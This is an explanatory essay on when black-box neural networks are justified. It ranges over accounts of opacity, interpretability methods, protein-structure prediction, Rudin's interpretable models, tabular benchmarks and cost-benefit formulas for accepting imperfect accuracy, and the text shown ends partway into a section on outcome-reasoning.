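# When black-box neural networks are justified: recognising patterns without a known algorithm and preprocessing sensor data

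## What makes a neural network a black box?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers choose how these operations are arranged, but an automatic procedure called training uses examples to set most of the numbers in them, called weights. Neural networks recognise objects in pictures, transcribe speech and turn the raw signals of scanners and telescopes into images. Usually nobody can say how a particular network gets from its input to its output, so engineers and philosophers call it a black box, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. The property that makes a system a black box is called opacity.

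People can check a written procedure, argue about it and correct it, but they lose much of that ability when they use a black box. One common reason for accepting this loss is that some tasks have no written procedure to use instead. How good a reason this is depends partly on what exactly a person lacks when a system is opaque. This isn't obvious, because anyone with a copy of a network can print out every number in it.

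### What a network computes

The smallest part of a network is a unit, or artificial neuron, which combines several weighted inputs into one output. In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen illustrates this with the decision whether to go to a cheese festival. Three inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, represent whether the weather is good, whether a partner will come along and whether public transport runs nearby. The unit multiplies them by the weights 6, 2 and 2, adds the products and gives 1 (go) if the sum exceeds a threshold of 5, and otherwise 0. With these weights, the weather alone determines the output, since company and transport together reach only 4. If the threshold drops to 3, company and transport together are enough even in bad weather. In general, the unit gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b > 0,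 where the x are the inputs, the w are the weights, and b, the bias, is the threshold with its sign reversed.

A network stacks such units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The online tutorial *Hello Deep Learning* builds one that recognises handwritten digits. The network receives a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of 784 numbers, multiplies the list by a first table of 128 by 784 weights (100,352 in total) and replaces every negative result with zero. Further arithmetic of the same sort produces ten scores, one for each digit.

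Nobody fills in such a table by hand. The weights usually start as random numbers, and training corrects them bit by bit. Suppose the network reads a 9 as an 8. The training program works out a slight change to the weights that moves the output a little towards 9, makes the change and goes on to other pictures. This only works if the units respond smoothly. With a hard threshold, a tiny change in one weight can flip a unit from 0 to 1 and upset the answers on all the other pictures, so Nielsen replaces the threshold with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1. The effect of small changes is then close to a plain sum:

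Δoutput ≈ Σⱼ (∂output/∂wⱼ) Δwⱼ + (∂output/∂b) Δb

Each derivative gives the direction, and roughly the amount, that the output changes when one weight changes. To determine which direction is right, the training program uses a loss function L, which penalises each answer according to its distance from the correct label. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes training as a search for a function f that makes the expected penalty E[L(f(X), Y)] small, where X stands for the inputs and Y for the labels.

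A small penalty on the training pictures proves little by itself, because a network with enough weights can fit those pictures and still fail on others. Developers therefore run a held-out test, in which they keep some labelled examples out of the training and count how many the finished network gets right. If they drew those examples at random from the same source as the rest, the result estimates the network's accuracy on further examples from that source. The estimate can be precise. For example, if the network gets 96 percent of 10,000 held-out pictures right, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. But the estimate applies only to pictures of that kind, and the test doesn't show why the network gave any particular answer. Duede calls this support for a network's outputs inductive, and says most disciplines require more before they accept a claim.

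### A task specified by examples

In contrast to a neural network, an explicit algorithm is a procedure written as steps that a person can state, check and change. For example, one simple method of sorting numbers goes through the list from left to right and moves each number left past every larger one. After it has dealt with the third number, the first three are in order; after the fourth, the first four are, and so on to the end of the list. A person can see why these steps must work and prove that they sort every list, including lists nobody has tried.

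The same approach soon fails for digits. A 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right, but Nielsen finds that any attempt to make such rules precise runs into exceptions and special cases. People read digits easily without being able to say how. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* therefore presents a 74-line program that learns from examples and recognises digits with over 96 percent accuracy.

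Those 74 lines are an explicit algorithm for training the network, and with different pictures much the same lines would produce a network for some other task. The procedure for reading digits is in the weights that training produces. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning from the algorithm that the system has learned. A person can understand the first completely and know almost nothing about the second. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. No one has a definition of a 9 as precise as the specification of a sorted list. The labelled pictures are the only specification, and they don't provide a basis for a proof of correctness.

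### Why visible weights are not enough

Someone could work out the digit network's answer for a single picture by hand, check every step of the arithmetic, and still be unable to say what about the picture made the network read it as a 9 and not a 4. At five seconds per multiplication, the first table would take about 139 hours and the later tables less, so the whole calculation would take about a month of working days.

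The festival unit was different because its inputs had names, so we knew that the weight of 6 applied to the weather. In the digit network, a weight applies to the brightness of one pixel. The product is added to 783 others, and the sum feeds units that stand for nothing anyone has named. Creel grants that a person could trace all the neurons' responses to a new image, at least in a smaller network, and so predict the classification. It would still be unclear why the network classified the image successfully and how much each neuron contributed. Duede describes such a network as mathematically transparent but lacking intelligible meaning, because every weight is open to inspection but in general no one can translate the weights into statements about the network's subject matter.

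### Three accounts of opacity

Philosophers first discussed opacity in relation to computer simulations, such as climate models, rather than neural networks. Paul Humphreys wrote in 2004 that many simulations are "epistemically opaque" because people cannot directly inspect and verify most of their steps. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) sets out Humphreys's more general 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. For example, no human being could go through the steps of a large climate simulation one by one, however diligent they were.

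Beisbart finds two gaps in this definition. It leaves open whether knowing an element means knowing that it exists, what it does, or that its result is correct. It also leaves open which elements are relevant, which creates a dilemma. If the elements are large pieces of the computation, there are few of them and a scientist can know something about each, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. According to Beisbart's summary, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed to repair the definition by calling a computation opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. Beisbart considers this too narrow and proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

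Beisbart has simulations in mind, but the small digit network supports his definition. A patient person can check its arithmetic by hand in a month, so it is close to transparent on the hand-checking definition, but after checking it they understand no better why the answer is a 9. Beisbart's definition also allows for degrees of opacity. A network with a hundred units is easier to understand than one with a billion weights, and either may become less opaque as methods for studying it improve.

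Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by which part of a system a person knows. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models can lack it even though people wrote every line of code, because modellers make the sub-models work together using fixes that have no theoretical basis. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Two standard software packages in cosmology contained coding errors that scientists found only by computing the same function with both and comparing the results. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, which no one could discover by examining the algorithm or the code. Examining them won't reveal faulty data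 either. For example, a program that predicts reoffending from past arrests inherits any racial skew in who gets arrested.

Creel argues that the three kinds of transparency are independent and that any one of them may be enough for a given purpose. This distinction is useful for neural networks because they are more transparent in some ways than in others. A trained network lacks functional transparency because no one knows the rules it follows. Opinions differ slightly on structural transparency. Creel allows that in one sense a person can see how a smaller network's code works, while Duede, who builds on her scheme, denies this because nobody can tell how the weights implement an algorithm that nobody can state. Run transparency is often achievable, since a laboratory can record which pictures it used for training, where they came from and which version of the network ran on which machine.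 Many of the errors that matter in practice arise in the training data or in how the network was run.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026) list in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Publication ends secrecy, and education helps people who cannot read code, but neither does much about complexity, which leaves a network's builders as puzzled as its users. Burrell traced this last kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. The sources can occur separately. For example, COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box because its owner keeps it private, but Doboszewski and Elder note that, according to its documentation, it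 is not too complex to follow. From here on, opacity means the kind that comes from complexity.

### Interpreting and explaining

There are two ways to give a user something more readable than a table of weights. One is to build an interpretable model, which is restricted in form so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The festival unit is an example, as is an ordinary linear regression with a few variables, where each coefficient gives the effect of one observed variable. The other is to keep the black box and add a second model that explains it.

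LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, works in the second way, and Creel describes its use on a network that makes medical diagnoses. LIME produces many slightly altered versions of one patient's record, runs the network on all of them and fits a simple linear model to the answers. In the linear model, fever and aching muscles might count most towards "flu". Doctors who distrust a diagnosis given without reasons can compare these features with their own judgement. But the network still makes the diagnosis, and it may reach its answers in a different way even if the linear model agrees with it on almost every altered record. LIME also has to fit a new linear model for the next patient. An interpretable model cannot have this mismatch between explanation and method, because the explanation that the user reads is the calculation that produced the answer.

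Researchers use these words inconsistently. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, also distinguish between models that people can understand unaided and black boxes that need additional tools, but they apply "interpretation" to both. They also report an objection to the common assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. The objection has some force, because a regression with ten thousand variables is linear but too large for anyone to keep in mind.

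### How much of a network researchers can read

A third possibility is mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out what the parts of a network do. Its modern history starts in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the inside of an image-recognition network and found that its early layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. The network had learned to detect edges during training, without anyone programming it to do so.

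Later work turned to language models, networks that predict the next word of a text, and some of it produced real explanations. For example, researchers studied how one model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". They found a group of components that detect that one name occurs twice, others that suppress the repeated name, and others that copy the remaining one to the output. Together, these components carry out an algorithm that a person can follow. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this case among the strongest evidence in the field and concludes that people can reverse-engineer the mechanisms inside networks "at least in some cases". The best cases each explain a single well-defined behaviour in a system that has a great many.

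To get beyond single behaviours, researchers use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. By mid-2024 these worked on models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues note that some features never become active, some are duplicates, and the set of features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. This makes it harder to treat the features as the true parts of the model. The survey still describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes growing calls for more rigorous foundations. Researchers can interpret fragments of some networks, but far too little for a user to follow each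 output from start to finish.

### Recognition and preprocessing

The case for using opaque networks is especially strong for two tasks. The first is recognising things such as digits, faces or tumours when no one has managed to write down how to do it. The second is preprocessing, in which a network turns raw sensor readings into cleaned, labelled or reconstructed data for a later step, often a program or statistical analysis that people can read.

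Creel opens her paper with a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The detector registers about 600 million collisions a second, and a sorting procedure keeps about 100 of them. When she wrote, physicists there were considering deep networks for the sorting. The networks were faster than the old procedures but left no way to reconstruct why one collision was interesting and another was not. Creel quotes a description of the change as "a nightmare". Everything physicists later computed from the surviving collisions would depend on a selection that no one could inspect, even if the later computation were readable.

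Doboszewski and Elder are less worried about a similar case, the Event Horizon Telescope. This worldwide network of radio dishes samples its targets so sparsely that many very different images would fit the same readings, so an algorithm has to add assumptions to produce one. Some astronomers regard the algorithm as part of the telescope. Doboszewski and Elder argue that a neural network could take over the algorithm's role even if no one could interpret the network, provided that other methods give independent checks on the image.

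## Which tasks have no known algorithm?

When engineers defend an opaque network, they often say that its task has no known algorithm. They can't mean that no procedure exists, because the trained network is one. They mean that nobody has an explicit algorithm for it. This is true of some tasks that people give to networks and false of others, depending on the situation:

| Situation | Example | Does "no known algorithm" apply? |
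| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can state a procedure | Recognising a face | Yes |
| Scientists know the governing laws but cannot turn them into a usable procedure | Finding a protein's shape from its sequence | Yes, in practice |
| An algorithm exists but takes too long | Simulating heat flow in thousands of designs | No, the reason for the network is speed |
| An adequate algorithm exists | Sorting a list | No |

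### Skills that people cannot put into words

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi used face recognition to illustrate his claim that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million others, yet they usually can't say how. Polanyi added that the police could get part of this knowledge from witnesses by letting them choose from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But the witnesses still couldn't say how they matched a picture to the face they remembered.

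In 2014 the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to a problem in automation. A programmer needs the steps of a task, but the people who can do the task can't supply them. Those people can supply examples, though. Anyone who can recognise a dog can label thousands of photographs of dogs, and a network can learn from those labels.

Polanyi's argument is about what people can say about their own skills. A machine might do the same job in a different way that somebody can write down. Strong chess players can't fully explain how they judge a position either, but in 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) describes how Deep Blue relied heavily on brute-force search and a function that scored board positions. So we can't conclude that face recognition has no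 explicit algorithm just because people can't describe how they do it. Attempts to write such algorithms are better evidence.

Some of these attempts were expert systems, programs made of rules that specialists supplied. One, MYCIN, used hundreds of rules to diagnose bacterial infections from a doctor's yes-or-no answers. Rowan and Doostan say expert systems declined because they depended on existing expert knowledge, struggled with more complex problems and failed to generalise.

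The 2012 ImageNet competition allowed a direct comparison between hand-designed and learned image features. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. The strongest conventional entries used hand-designed features such as SIFT, which describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. The programs summarised many of these descriptions as a long list of numbers and gave the list to a trained classifier. The best of these entries had an error rate of 26.2 percent. AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned its features from the pixels and had an error rate of 15.3 percent. The winning network in 2015 had an error rate of 3.6 percent.

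The competition compared programs that used learned features with programs that used features people had designed, and the learned features were much better. Both kinds of program learned from examples, so the competition did not test purely written rules. Rowan and Doostan list computer vision among the tasks where explicit rules "would be impossible to enumerate". The result shows that years of skilled work had not produced an adequate alternative, though a competition can't prove that writing such rules is impossible.

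Teachers of machine learning were giving practical advice on this choice well before 2012. MIT's *When to Consider Neural Networks* (2004), a slide from an introductory AI course, repeats a checklist from the slides for Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. It recommends considering a network under these conditions:

- The input is high-dimensional, for example raw sensor readings.
- The output is a category or a number.
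- The output is a list of values.
- The data may contain noise.
- The form of the target function is unknown.
- Human readability of the result is unimportant.

If the target function, the true relation between inputs and outputs, is known to be a straight line, ordinary regression can estimate its slope and intercept well. If its form is unknown, a network may be preferable because it can fit many forms. But not knowing the form is a weaker condition than having no known algorithm. The form is also unknown for many tables of customer or patient records, and simple models often do well on those. Raw sensor input is a better sign that a network is needed, because the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence about whether a photograph contains a dog, and a short formula in terms of pixels is unlikely to work. Whether it is important that people can read the model depends less on the task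 than on who will use the result and for what.

### Known laws without a usable procedure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Nobody can look at a sequence of amino acids and see the shape, so Polanyi's paradox doesn't apply. But scientists know the forces involved, which *Decoding How Proteins Fold* (2025) lists as van der Waals interactions, hydrogen bonds, electrostatic forces and the effects of the solvent. In principle, a program could calculate the energy of every possible shape and choose the one with the lowest energy.

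Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1968 that a protein could not realistically find its folded shape by random search. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes, and trying them all at 10¹³ a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. Real proteins fold quickly, so they must fold some other way. *Remote Homology Detection in Proteins Using Graphical Models* (2013) describes the common explanation that they fold along "funnels", which rule out most shapes very early.

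This resolves the paradox for nature, but it didn't give programmers a fast method. The same work notes that even the most simplified physical models can be computationally intractable. Most proteins have more than 50 amino acids, and *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes physics-based simulation as still infeasible for structures that large.

AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. Its input includes the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across these relatives, they are probably close in the folded protein. The network uses such evidence to describe how each pair of positions is related. It repeatedly adjusts these descriptions in sets of three, because the distances between any three points have to form a triangle,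 and then calculates the coordinates of the atoms. It learned to do this from structures that laboratories had measured.

The main test of such systems is CASP, a biennial experiment that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as blind because participants predict unreleased structures. The usual score, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), runs from 0 to 100 and measures how similar the predicted structure is to the real one. Physics-based models typically won until the first AlphaFold competed in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92. John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and ESMFold (2023)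 predicted the structures of more than 600 million proteins.

Biologists still don't have an explicit procedure, and they disagree about how much AlphaFold has explained. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) credits it with largely solving the prediction problem but calls it a black box that "casts little light on the process of folding". For example, it doesn't explain why particular mutations make a protein misfold. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is more favourable. It considers AlphaFold 2 a "better-reduced" description of folding than the best physical theories, meaning one that compresses the problem more, because it needs far fewer calculations per protein than a simulation. But a description that needs little computation can still explain little to people who can't read it. The predictions also have gaps. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots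 in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) reports that AlphaFold-based methods struggle to predict one ancestral fold correctly.

Protein folding arguably has an algorithm, though a slow one, since a large enough computer could simulate the physics. But nobody could run that simulation on ordinary proteins to produce training examples, so AlphaFold had to learn from laboratory measurements. When people can run an algorithm at least sometimes, they can use its results to train a network and later to check it.

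### When an algorithm already exists

Engineers use neural networks to approximate numerical solvers for differential equations. For example, a solver can calculate how heat spreads through a machine part, but running it on thousands of possible designs may take too long. Engineers can run it on a sample of the designs, train a network on the solver's inputs and outputs, and use the network for the rest. Rowan and Doostan, who call this approach operator learning, write that such networks need a fraction of the computation and are typically accurate if the new inputs lie within the range of the training examples.

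Here speed, rather than the lack of a known algorithm, has to justify using the network. Engineers can measure how much time it saves and how much accuracy it loses. The same applies to networks that reconstruct medical scans faster than older methods do, and to the fast collision-sorting networks that Creel discussed.

Sometimes even speed does not justify a black-box model, because an adequate method is already available. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) gives an example from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google was using air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's proprietary machine-learning model. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it as dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin argues that the Environmental Protection Agency's free, well-tested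 index would have given a reliable answer.

### Simple models on meaningful data

Rudin thinks people use black boxes far more often than they need to. She calls it a myth that accuracy requires giving up interpretability, and she proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns record things like a person's age or the date of an inspection. On such data, she says, neural networks and other complex models often do no better than much simpler ones.

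Part of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, records of cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The researchers gained much more by using their models' results to find errors and false assumptions in the data, then reprocessing it. The most accurate models they found were sparse and used features developed this way.

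Rudin's best-known example is a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. An algorithm called CORELS produced it from records in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest if any of these three rules applies, and otherwise predicts none:

1. The person is male and 18 to 20 years old.
2. The person is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three prior offences.
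3. The person has more than three prior offences.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.005, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5 percent of the training cases. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to exclude most of them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

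*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, compares such rule lists with the court program COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Over ten test sets, mean accuracy was 66.5 percent for the rule lists and 66.0 percent for COMPAS, well within the variation between test sets (standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.9 points). Both had much higher false positive rates for Black people than for white people, so a readable model can have the same disparity.

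The comparison is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is opaque because its workings are secret, and Rudin points out that experts designed it without machine learning. But she also cites other studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well. The records may not contain enough information for any model to do much better than 66 percent accuracy.

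She also offers a general explanation. For a given dataset, the *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. If the data are limited and noisy, many different models fit them nearly equally well, and a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. This isn't guaranteed, and the size of the set depends on the data. On ImageNet in 2012, the best model with hand-designed features was 11 percentage points less accurate than the best network, so it was far outside the set.

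### What the benchmarks show

Several studies have since tested interpretable models on many tables at once. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven interpretable additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. An additive model calculates its output as a sum of separate terms:

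score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve for one column of the table, so a person can plot it and see, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. One popular version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), can also include terms for pairs of columns.

In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a comparison of six methods on 40 datasets, the EBM had an average rank of 2.75. This was slightly better than the 2.80 of LightGBM, a strong method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. More compact interpretable models trailed the leaders by an average of 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison did not include any neural networks, however.

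*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model, including neural networks, on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It rated the models with the Elo system, which chess players use to predict who will win. After tuning, and with several versions of each model combined, the best network scored 1569, the EBM 1292 and linear models 919. The 277-point gap between the network and the EBM means the network should do better on about 83 percent of datasets.

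That looks bad for Rudin, but an Elo rating counts wins and ignores their size. These are the AUCs on four of the datasets, where TabM is one of the strongest networks:

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | TabM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness club | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.818 |
| "Is this a good customer" | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.744 |
| "Give me some credit" | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.871 |

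On these tables the EBM is never more than 0.007 behind the network, while the linear model ranges from level with the network to far behind it. The EBM did worse on a dataset with over a thousand columns describing molecules, where its error was 13 percent higher than TabM's. So Rudin's claim holds up reasonably well if "simple" includes additive models and the columns are meaningful, but it is often wrong for plain linear models.

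She could fairly reply that a fixed dataset is the wrong test. In New York the improvement came from interpreting the results and changing the data, which a benchmark rules out. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could improve performance and change their ranking. I don't know of a benchmark that measures this kind of improvement, and one would be hard to build because its results would depend on the analysts' skill.

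The choice of datasets also limits what her evidence covers. Erickson and colleagues found at least 16 datasets of handwritten digits or letters in earlier benchmarks and excluded them, because they considered it outdated to treat such images as tables. In a table of manhole inspections, an inspector has already written down what was wrong with each manhole, and the simple model starts from that judgement. If we had only photographs of the manholes, someone or something would first have to recognise the faults.

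### Interpretable image classifiers

Rudin argues that even image recognition doesn't require a complete black box. Her example is a network that she and colleagues built to identify birds. During training, a special layer picks out parts of the training pictures as prototypes, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new picture, the network measures how similar its parts are to each prototype and adds up the results:

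score for a species = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where each s is the similarity to one prototype and each w is its weight. A user can see which part of the picture resembled which prototype and how much each resemblance counted. Unlike the explanations that LIME produces, this sum is the calculation that determines the answer.

Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review she co-wrote, claims more broadly that many techniques add substantial interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the hardest vision benchmarks.

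Only the last part of the bird classifier is interpretable, though. A user can see that the network rated two throats as similar, but it learned its measure of similarity in training, and its earlier layers remain opaque. Nobody has written down what makes a throat look like a sparrow's. Even so, the example shows that a task without a known algorithm may allow a partly interpretable model, which is a good reason to try building one before settling for a complete black box.

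### How an algorithm can become known

People can also find an algorithm for a task that had none, sometimes with the help of a network. One method is symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Rowan and Doostan describe doing this with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate formulas, keeps the better ones, and changes and recombines them over many rounds. Symbolic regression can work well on ordinary tables too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real-world datasets and found that symbolic regression and EBMs predicted numerical values most accurately. They excluded artificial datasets, many of which come from exact physics equations and would have favoured methods that search for formulas.

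The search becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Miles Cranmer and colleagues therefore trained a network first and then fitted formulas to its parts. For a system of particles, their network has the form

aᵢ = g(xᵢ, Σⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where xᵢ describes particle i and aᵢ is its acceleration. The function h calculates an effect of one particle on another, and g turns the sum of these effects into an acceleration. Both are small neural networks. In Newtonian physics, h would be the force between two particles and g would divide the total force by the mass. The researchers trained the network to use as few numbers as possible to represent each effect, recorded the inputs and outputs of h, and ran symbolic regression on them. In this way they recovered known force laws.

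They then applied the method to a simulation of dark matter and found a new formula for how concentrated the dark matter is at a given place. The formula was easier to read than the network and generalised better to data unlike the training data.

A short formula isn't necessarily an explanation. Rowan and Doostan criticise researchers in this field for treating an equation as interpretable just because it has few terms, and argue that scientists need to understand the mechanism behind it. They doubt that a discovery can be both new and interpretable without prior knowledge to connect it to. This objection is less serious for the narrower purpose here, because a person can check and change a formula without knowing why it holds.

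Another route is to have a network write a program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a piece of code. A separate program runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied twice, his method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can check this method by expanding the algebra, without understanding the language models.

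AlphaEvolve also wrote a short function for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. According to DeepMind, the function recovers 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. DeepMind preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because engineers can read and debug the function.

AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score every attempt automatically. This is straightforward for matrix multiplication, because the correct product has an exact definition. For photographs, the available score is usually agreement with human labels, so even a readable program for recognising dogs would need testing on photographs held out from its development.

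## When is using a black box justified?

The lack of a known algorithm answers only one objection to a black box, that its developers should have used the algorithm. It leaves open whether the network's answers are good enough for their purpose, whether a person should do the task instead, and whether anyone should do it at all. For example, nobody has an explicit algorithm for telling from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal, and a network trained on police photographs might even do well on a held-out test. Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that the network would still be unreliable, because experts have good reason to think that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality.

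### Three uses for a black box

In 2019 the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm defended the use of black boxes in science and engineering. She had informally asked colleagues why they avoided deep learning, and most said they would not know how to interpret the results. Holm argued that scientists already rely on human judgement that nobody can fully explain, and she described three situations in which a black box is useful.

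In the first case Holm describes, a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. Her example comes from her own field, where researchers study the internal structure of materials in micrographs, which are pictures taken through a microscope. Before they can measure anything, they have to segment the picture by assigning every pixel to a kind of object. Usually someone outlines the objects by hand, which takes so long that researchers plan doctoral theses and factory quality checks to need as little of it as possible. A network can segment micrographs with high but imperfect accuracy, and Holm considered the time saved worth a few disputed pixels.

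In the second situation, errors may have serious consequences, but the black box gives the best results. Holm's less controversial example is a system that helps radiologists find cancers, since a doctor checks its answers. Self-driving cars are harder to justify because nobody can check each decision in time. She expected them to become safer than human drivers eventually, but thought that the decision to let them drive would also depend on people's values.

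In the third case, the output gives researchers an idea. For example, after a network predicted people's sex from images of their retinas, researchers began to look for a previously unnoticed difference between male and female retinas.

Holm added that her first two cases assume a user who knows the costs and can say clearly which result is best. Users often can't, and a network may also be biased or fail on inputs unlike its training data.

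### How accurate is accurate enough?

Holm's first case can be written as a formula. Let V be the value of a right answer, C the cost of a wrong one and p the probability that the network is right. The average gain per answer is

pV − (1 − p)C

which is positive when

p > C/(C + V)

If the loss from a wrong answer is a ninth of the gain from a right one (C = V/9), the network is worth using when more than 10 percent of its answers are right. Advertisers are often in this position, because an unwanted advertisement costs them little and a sale may bring in a lot. If the loss is 99 times the gain (C = 99V), more than 99 percent of the answers have to be right. At 98 percent, the network would lose an average of 0.02 × 99V − 0.98V = V per answer.

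This compares the network with doing nothing. In practice somebody usually does the task already. If the existing method is right with probability q and costs s more per answer than the network, then the network is the better choice when

(p − q)(V + C) + s > 0

Suppose a person is right 99 percent of the time and a network 97 percent. When C = V/9, the lost accuracy costs about 0.022V per answer, so even a small saving in labour makes up for it. When C = 99V, it costs 2V, so the saving would have to be worth twice as much as a right answer. In Holm's second case, p is greater than q, so the network is better even if it saves no labour, and its advantage grows as errors become more expensive.

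The formula treats all errors as equally bad, although missing a tumour is usually worse than raising a false alarm. It adds up harms and benefits as if they all went to one person, but a company may save money while its customers suffer from the mistakes. It also requires a value of p for the cases the network will process in use, which a test on old data may not provide.

The formula also treats each answer separately, which is especially a problem in preprocessing, where a later calculation combines thousands of answers. Suppose round particles with a radius of 10 pixels cover 10 percent of a micrograph, and the network draws every boundary one pixel too far out. The area of each particle grows by a factor of (11/10)² = 1.21. Only 2.1 percent of the pixels have the wrong label, so the network's accuracy is 97.9 percent, yet the particles appear to cover 12.1 percent of the picture, about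 a fifth too much. If the network had wrongly added about as many pixels as it wrongly removed, the errors would mostly have cancelled out. Holm's disputed pixels therefore do little harm only if the errors don't all go in the same direction.

### Judging the problem instead of the algorithm

In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, Rodu and Baiocchi (2020) call the usual defence of a black box "outcome-reasoning". People trust the algorithm because they have seen it make good predictions, without considering how it works. Competitions such as ImageNet rely on this reasoning, and an entrant whose program does badly can adjust it and try again.

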